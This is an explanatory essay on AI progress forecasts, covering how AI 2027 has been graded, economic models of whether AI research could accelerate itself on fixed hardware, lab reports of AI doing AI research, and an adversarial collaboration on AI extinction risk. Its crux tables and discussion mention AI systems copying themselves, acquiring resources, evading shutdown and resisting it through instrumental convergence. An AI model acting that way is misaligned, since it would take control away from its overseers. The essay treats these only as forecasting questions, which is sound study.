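*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, according to its team's own estimates. They estimated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in later gradings at 70% to 90%. The scenario allowed 33 months from publication to the end of 2027. At 65% of its pace, the same progress would take until the middle of 2029, and at 90% until the spring of 2028. In the seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and Larsen moved their median dates for strong AGI two years later, to 2030 and 2033 respectively, and Lifland moved his four years later, to 2035.

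AI 2027 was too fast on some details and too slow on others. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model at the end of 2025 had used 10^27 FLOP in training, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. But the US Defense Department signed large contracts with AI companies in mid-2025, over a year earlier than in the scenario.

These grades measure the less controversial part of the forecast. AI 2027 describes its predictions for 2025 and 2026 as largely straight-line extrapolations of compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. The effects of AI on AI research begin to dominate only in 2027. Someone who expected steady technical progress and no intelligence explosion would have made similar predictions for the first two years, so good grades so far are weak evidence for the 2027 predictions. Kokotajlo's record also suggests that he predicts technology better than its effects on society. In 2021 he wrote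 a scenario for the following five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but they report that its social predictions were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, and that he conceded this.

Adoption figures so far fit the normal-technology account better. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that their use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. According to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 80% in almost ten years. That would take about seven years if adoption follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies,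 with the odds that a firm uses AI growing at a constant rate.

That is faster than electricity, but the Census question counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use and numbers of users are poor measures of AI's importance. For example, a government adviser could use a chatbot once, for a few minutes, to set a country's tariffs.

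AI's abilities are strongest in software, where the barriers to using it are also among the lowest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Both figures could be true if coding used to take up 36% of the time spent on a release, and AI made coding 2.8 times as fast without speeding up the rest of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what users dislike. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this other work to shrink slowly. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over the corresponding work in AI research within months of learning to code.

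## Whether AI research can speed itself up without more computing power

*AI 2027* moves quickly from automated coding to superintelligence because AI takes over the research that improves AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether that could happen without more chips. A software intelligence explosion is software progress that keeps getting faster on fixed hardware. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except the hardware, including training methods, data and the programs around the model. They put the chance of such an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI could already do every part of an AI researcher's job and that people did nothing to slow it down. They hesitated to give a number because they did not want readers to fixate on it.

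Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who have all worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, think such an explosion unlikely. They expect experiments, data and the spread of AI through the whole economy to determine how fast AI advances. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu put AGI after 2045 but are convinced that the economy will eventually double every year or two. Barnett expects a transformed economy much sooner. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account, puts his estimate at 10 to 15 years and Erdil's at 30 to 35 or more. Barnett and Erdil therefore differ by about 20 years, even though they agree about how research works.

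Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two other feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Both depend on manufacturing new chips. The software loop could run much faster because it needs no new factories.

### Ideas from thinking and ideas from experience

Eth and Davidson treat intelligence mainly as the ability to find ideas by thinking. In their account, a company that can train a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same chips, and within a few years it will be able to run millions. The first copies might be slow. If each had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But they estimate that software efficiency has doubled every six months in recent years, and at that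 rate it would soon make up for the slowness.

Erdil and Barnett think researchers also need to learn from the world, which in AI means running experiments. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that, of the fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but admit they can't tell from it how far better thinking could replace experiments. They add that programming libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without causing an explosive acceleration in scientific progress.

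They also argue that research will be among the later jobs to be automated. They list 14 tasks of a medical scientist and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. By the time AI can do all 14, it should be able to do most other jobs, which are worth more than research. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of annual US productivity growth since 1988 to research and development, out of 1.9 points of growth in output per hour of work. They call their alternative a "general automation explosion".

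This argument is better at showing where AI companies will earn money than at refuting Eth and Davidson. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, unlike medical scientists, who handle toxic samples. A feedback loop in one small field could also keep accelerating even if that field contributed little to past growth. The claim about experiments is a stronger objection to their view, because it applies to AI research itself.

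### Why returns above 1 give acceleration

Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes three papers instead, it takes 1.5 months. If the number of papers needed for each doubling keeps growing by half, every doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into eight months.

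The parameter r summarises this contest between more researchers and harder problems. It is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time it takes, relative to the previous doubling, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

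This is less than 1 whenever r is greater than 1. In the equation dI/dt = c·I^a from the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson, a equals 2 − 1/r. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Improvement in software after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 13-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 46-fold |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4,096-fold |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | no finite value after month 5.6 |
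| 2 | 0.71 | no finite value after month 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.63 | no finite value after month 2.7 |

In practice, r must fall towards zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows, and nobody knows how far away that limit is. Progress could be alarming even with r below 1. If r is 0.7, software improves 32-fold in the first 300 days. Eth and Davidson compare this with the combined gain that better software, better chips and higher spending now produce in a year, and it would come when AI could already do AI research.

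The calculation also ignores the months it takes to train a new model. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If training times do not keep shrinking, the explosion never becomes infinite. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. He thinks economists' models have made this look easier than it is. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the period from the first automated researchers to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

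### Estimates from other software

Researchers can estimate r from historical data by comparing how often software efficiency doubled with how often the total amount of research doubled. Nobody records the amount of research directly, so Epoch AI used the number of people who had published papers in the field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
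| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, which uses the same kind of neural networks as language models. They calculated the last estimate themselves, by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, and they warn readers not to rely on it. They then raised their overall figure because the estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, and including either could double r. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4.

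These estimates all come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. At 0.5, software improves 13-fold in the first year of the table and then slows further, while at 2 the explosion is over in a few months. The measurements do little to narrow this range because the adjustments for new abilities and for fixed hardware are judgments, and each is about as large as the gap between a fizzle and an explosion.

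The two camps agree on the historical data. Davidson and Tom Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both Forethought papers draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and his colleagues, so the case for an explosion rests partly on a sceptic's estimates. Erdil and Barnett also accept that an explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers, but they think research needs other inputs too.

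### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The usual formula is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the number of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ). In the table, computing power is fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

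| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is below 1, the two are complements, and researchers eventually have to wait for experimental results. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Erdil and Barnett note that the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. They calculate that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Manufacturing is only loosely comparable to AI research, though, and Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI itself.

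Eth and Davidson answer that clever researchers would need fewer and smaller experiments. AI could find bugs before a run started, stop a run as soon as the result was clear, and predict the behaviour of a large model from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also concentrate on methods that need few experiments, such as better prompts and better software around an existing model. Each gain in efficiency also reduces the computing power the next experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model of GPT-3's size, anyone with a laptop could experiment at that scale.

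### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ.

θ sets the pace, φ describes whether existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. r is the ratio λ/(1 − φ). If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

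Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, from prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies used far more of it per researcher, as they would if the two were good substitutes. This gave an estimate of 2.58. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the company's best model, and those models were growing. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of such near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

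The same facts can support both answers. Suppose that computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Its use has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose that its largest training run has also grown 100-fold. Each researcher can still run the same number of full-size experiments, but each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company runs no fewer experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

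The data are too limited to show which reading is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024 to assume that research used a third as much as training at every company in every year. This means the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same year: experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power, and final training runs took 10%. The exact split would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

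The first estimate is also less secure than it looks, since it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the threshold for whether an explosion is possible lies between the two numbers.

The second version of the model weakens one of Eth and Davidson's replies. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but they also let the company train a better model with the same chips. If useful experiments have to grow with the best model, the number a company can run stays the same. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size would let it run a thousand times as many, but that would be a one-time gain. To sustain an explosion, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

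### What the companies report

Most of the evidence about AI doing AI research comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying code snippets from chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company reported that Claude wrote 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before its coding agent appeared, and that each person produced eight times as much code. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, since an agent may write more of it than a person would to do the same job. In an Anthropic survey, staff reported about a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview. METR's broader survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

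In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Cunningham and colleagues describe another Anthropic test, which compared decisions by Claude and by human researchers about what to do next in a project. Claude's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 models.

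OpenAI announced on 6 September, in a post called "Research acceleration", that by its own assessment it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to study. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's spending on coding agents there rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. His best guess was that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

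Outside assessments are rarer and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave the research questions from two unpublished papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

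More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, expressed more alarm in a paper that month. According to Exame, the paper said that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Clark had already estimated a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern when AI will be able to do the work, so Erdil and Barnett could accept an early date and still expect the automated researchers to run short of experiments.

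Both sides expect AI to supply more and more of the labour, but they disagree about how much progress that labour will produce. Figures on code, spending and leadership therefore cannot show which side is right. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models gained about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. An eightfold rise in code per person has so far had no obvious effect on this trend.

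A steady trend is not conclusive either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a reproduction number, similar to the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile example. This number measures the strength of the feedback relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. The paper shows that the number could pass 1 before anyone saw progress accelerate, and that progress could be rapid for other reasons while the number stayed below 1.

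### A threshold of 15% a point

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists who include Whitfill and Wu, have worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. Their condition is

r × (gain in research effort per point on the index) × (points gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

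They estimated r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Both had roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The last factor is about 6.5 index points per natural-log unit of efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop keeps going only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

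Nobody has measured the middle factor properly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent. If productivity rose fourfold over that range, as Anthropic's staff reported, it rose by 9% per point. It would have had to rise about ninefold to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research is not yet accelerating itself, but add that the gain per point has probably been increasing.

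Small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. One estimate in their review has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated. If the true gain was 1.4 to 2 times, as in METR's survey, it would amount to only 2% to 4% a point. Two of the team wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the calibration is a loose first draft and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

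Even a real acceleration might be short. Suppose that a training run spends half its computing power on each of two processes and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the run would still need half as much computing power as before, so efficiency could at most double. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar limit on labour. In the model, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Research requires every task to be done, so extra AI researchers help less and less while people still have to do some of the work. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which could slow progress further.

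Acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at optimising algorithms, coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but slowly at messier work. A pluralist would expect much of the economy to lag behind an explosion in AI research. Erdil and Barnett's position is the more pluralist one on this point.

Using past progress to predict progress on fixed hardware has a further problem. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many discoveries may therefore have helped only because computing power kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this may reflect what researchers were looking for, since people who expect larger machines every year have little reason to search for ideas that work on the ones they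 have.

### Fixing the chips and multiplying the researchers

The best way to distinguish the two models would be to measure how much faster research goes when a team gets far more AI labour but no more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI agents as a cheaper substitute for extra staff. Companies could also ask their managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

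The survey would be easy to run but probably could not settle the matter. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. With 100 times the researchers, effort rises twofold if σ is 0.5 and 30-fold if σ is 2. No company could hire that many people for an experiment, but it could run that many agents. OpenAI has already done something like this, without the controls. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But the share began very small, and OpenAI did not publish how much faster its algorithms improved as a result.

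A proper test would have to count the chips that run the agents separately from those that run their experiments. It would also have to try the agents' discoveries in a much larger training run, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether small experiments are enough. If 100 times the labour only doubled the rate of useful discoveries, Eth and Davidson would need to explain how a feedback loop with such limited gains could lead to explosive progress. If it raised the rate 30-fold and the discoveries also worked in the larger run, Erdil and Barnett would lose their main reason for expecting experiments to limit the speed of progress.

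## An eight-week experiment with people who disagreed about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity and paid them to work out why they disagreed. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported that the two sides could explain each other's arguments by the end, but their views had barely converged.

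### From a tournament to a collaboration

The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters made forecasts about the main dangers to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, which made their disagreement about 2100 harder to explain.

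The experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but this is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because a person can expect AI to improve quickly and still expect people to keep control of it.

Some readers thought the tournament was a poor test of the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never been properly introduced to the case for AI extinction, and couldn't absorb it in two months while working on a dozen other questions. The institute therefore designed a follow-up about AI alone, with fewer people and more support.

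The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and had stood out for their reasoning and for working well with others. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. They were found through a wide search and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Some sceptics disliked their label, and one said that people on his side regarded a 1% risk as high.

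The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants debated it on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and most questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

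The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 short questions, which took participants about ten minutes each, and four longer ones, which took about an hour each. All but one concerned events up to 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

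### Changes of mind and their causes

The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The same person held the group's middle forecast before and after, so the median fell when that person went from 25% to 20%. The reason was that the reaction in recent months had been stronger than expected.

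Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One of the five had started at 0.000001%. On a call, this participant guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The participant then concluded that the forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten. This reasoning is sound because a consistent forecaster's current probability is the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so they cannot expect it to rise on average.

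Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The two sides might not have understood each other. They might have expected different things of AI by 2030, or different things over the longer term. Or they might have disagreed about matters well beyond AI.

To test the first explanation, the organisers asked everyone at the end to give the three best arguments for each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory. The concerned participants gave much the same list when they described the sceptics' case. The sceptics also described the concerned side's case well, citing the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial incentives to be careless. They added the argument that people should guard against terrible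 outcomes even when these are unlikely. The concerned participants seldom mentioned this, presumably because they didn't think the outcome unlikely.

In the body of their report, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement, but in the conclusion they call it strong. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because people can list the steps of an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. But if ignorance of the arguments had caused most of the gap, 80 hours of reading and debate should have moved the sceptics by more than 0.02 percentage points.

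### The value of an answer

The earlier definition of a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view, leaves out how likely each answer is. The median sceptic gave only a 0.25% chance that AI would cause two large and escalating disasters by 2030, but would have put the risk at 1.3%, thirteen times the starting figure, if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and reserve "crux" for questions that a person expects, on average, to learn a lot from.

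They measure this with the value of information (VOI). Let U be the catastrophe and C the possible crux. Then

VOI = P(C) · K(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) · K(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens, and

K(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. If a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, K is the improvement in score that a person should expect from replacing the forecast q with p when p is right. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur has the largest possible VOI, which equals the entropy of the person's forecast, a measure of how uncertain they were to begin with.

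The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a good crux for a concerned participant. The person starts at 25% and thinks the crux has a 20% chance of happening. They would go down to 6.2% if it happened and up to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. With logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits, K is 0.178 in the first case and 0.008 in the second, so

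VOI = 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.042 bits.

The entropy of a 25% forecast is 0.811 bits, so the crux is worth about 5.2% of what the oracle could reveal.

This percentage can make the crux seem less useful than it is. The person's forecast would move by 18.8 points in one case and 4.7 in the other, a probability-weighted average of 7.5 points. The oracle would move it by 37.5 points on average, so the crux moves the forecast a fifth as far. The entropy measure gives a lower share because, for modest changes, it rises roughly with the square of the movement. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many of their sceptics gave tiny probabilities, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

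The example is typical of the best questions that participants found. For the median participant, the most informative question with an answer due by 2030 had 5.3% of the oracle's value in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. The table of selected questions, which also gives medians, shows that none of these questions did this well for a whole group.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Share of oracle's value, concerned | Share of oracle's value, sceptics |
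|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
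| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each group's best question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this was mere deference, because a sceptic who learns that superforecasters have become worried can infer that something alarming has happened by 2030, even without knowing what. But the question doesn't help anyone find the source of the disagreement, since it only replaces "what would change my mind?" with "what would change my colleagues' minds?". It is also little use for persuading the other side. The median sceptic would not have revised their own forecast at all if the alignment researchers had halved theirs. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently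 from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them later.

The low values for progress in AI itself are more surprising. The mathematics question covers the Collatz conjecture, the Millennium Prize problems and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. Alpöge and Claude claim to have proved it, which led Elon Musk to announce superintelligence, and the answer will be yes if the proof holds up and a panel decides that the AI supplied its key pieces. The sceptics gave a yes twice the probability that the concerned group did. Yet the answer would not change either group's forecast much. The median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no, and the median sceptic would put it at 0.12% and 0.10%.

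Some questions probably scored badly because of their wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, a tendency called instrumental convergence. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it had no value for the median member of either group. One concerned participant said such demonstrations would not be very difficult to produce.

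### Why the best shared crux would barely narrow the gap

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculate a value of discrimination (VOD), which is the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. They measure disagreement by adding what each person would gain in score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts p and q this comes to

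D = (p − q) · [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))].

VOD is D now minus the weighted average of D after a yes and D after a no. The weights come from the geometric mean of the two people's odds on the crux. A positive VOD means the pair should converge, and a negative one means they should move further apart.

The best convergent crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The evaluators may test this in real conditions or close simulations, and they decide what counts as doing it effectively. This question, in one of its two versions, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

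The table shows three pairs, under the pseudonyms the researchers gave them. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last column uses the logarithmic measure.

| Pair and question | Chance of yes (sceptic, concerned) | Gap now | Gap after yes | Gap after no | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake and Yael, dangerous capabilities | 15%, 31.5% | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 | −5.4% |
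| Flint and Riley, dangerous capabilities | 1%, 55% | 28.9 | 33.7 | 22.8 | −23.2% |
| Claire and Riley, alignment researchers | 1%, 20% | 30.0 | 15.0 | 33.8 | +10.3% |

Blake and Yael are the median pair for this question. A yes would widen the gap between them, moving Yael from 22.9% to 30.5% and Blake only from 0.20% to 0.22%. A no would narrow it, because Yael would drop to 19.4%. Weighted by their combined estimate of a 22.2% chance of a yes, the two effects largely cancel. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale to the gap of 22.7 points and get 21.48, a narrowing of 1.2 points. A plain weighted average of the gaps after a yes and after a no is 21.7, a narrowing of one point.

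The cancellation follows from the rule that the sceptic with the tiny forecast discovered. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5% estimate of the crux, the two later forecasts average 22.9%, the same as now. If Blake had also given the crux a 31.5% chance, the expected gap in points would not have changed. It shrinks only because Blake gives the crux a lower chance, which pulls the combined estimate below Yael's and lowers Yael's average later forecast to 21.9%. The expected narrowing therefore depends both on how much the two disagree about the crux and on how much its answer matters to them.

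Flint and Riley fit this account. They disagree far more about whether the capabilities will appear, at 1% and 55%, and the same question should remove 23% of their disagreement. Claire and Riley show the reverse. Riley puts the chance of reassuring news from the alignment researchers at 20%, and Claire puts it at 1%. The combined estimate is lower than Riley's, so on average Riley ends up more worried, while Claire's level of worry doesn't change.

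A good convergent crux must also mean the same thing to both sides. One question with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year up to 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the groups' ranges did not overlap. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, yet it was expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by 5%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as proof that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others saw it as proof that people had learned to control it.

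Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that one question will rarely settle much between people who disagree a lot, because if such a question existed they would already disagree less. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since two people can disagree about the answer to that question as strongly as they do about the risk. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice thinks AGI is 99% likely, while Bob thinks it is 1% likely but would adopt Alice's view of the danger if AGI arrived. Learning whether it arrives should remove about 40% of their disagreement. The participants hadn't found a question like this that would be answered by 2030.

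### Agreement about AI by 2100, disagreement about what follows

The third explanation, different expectations for the long term, accounted for the disagreement much better. Both groups thought that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

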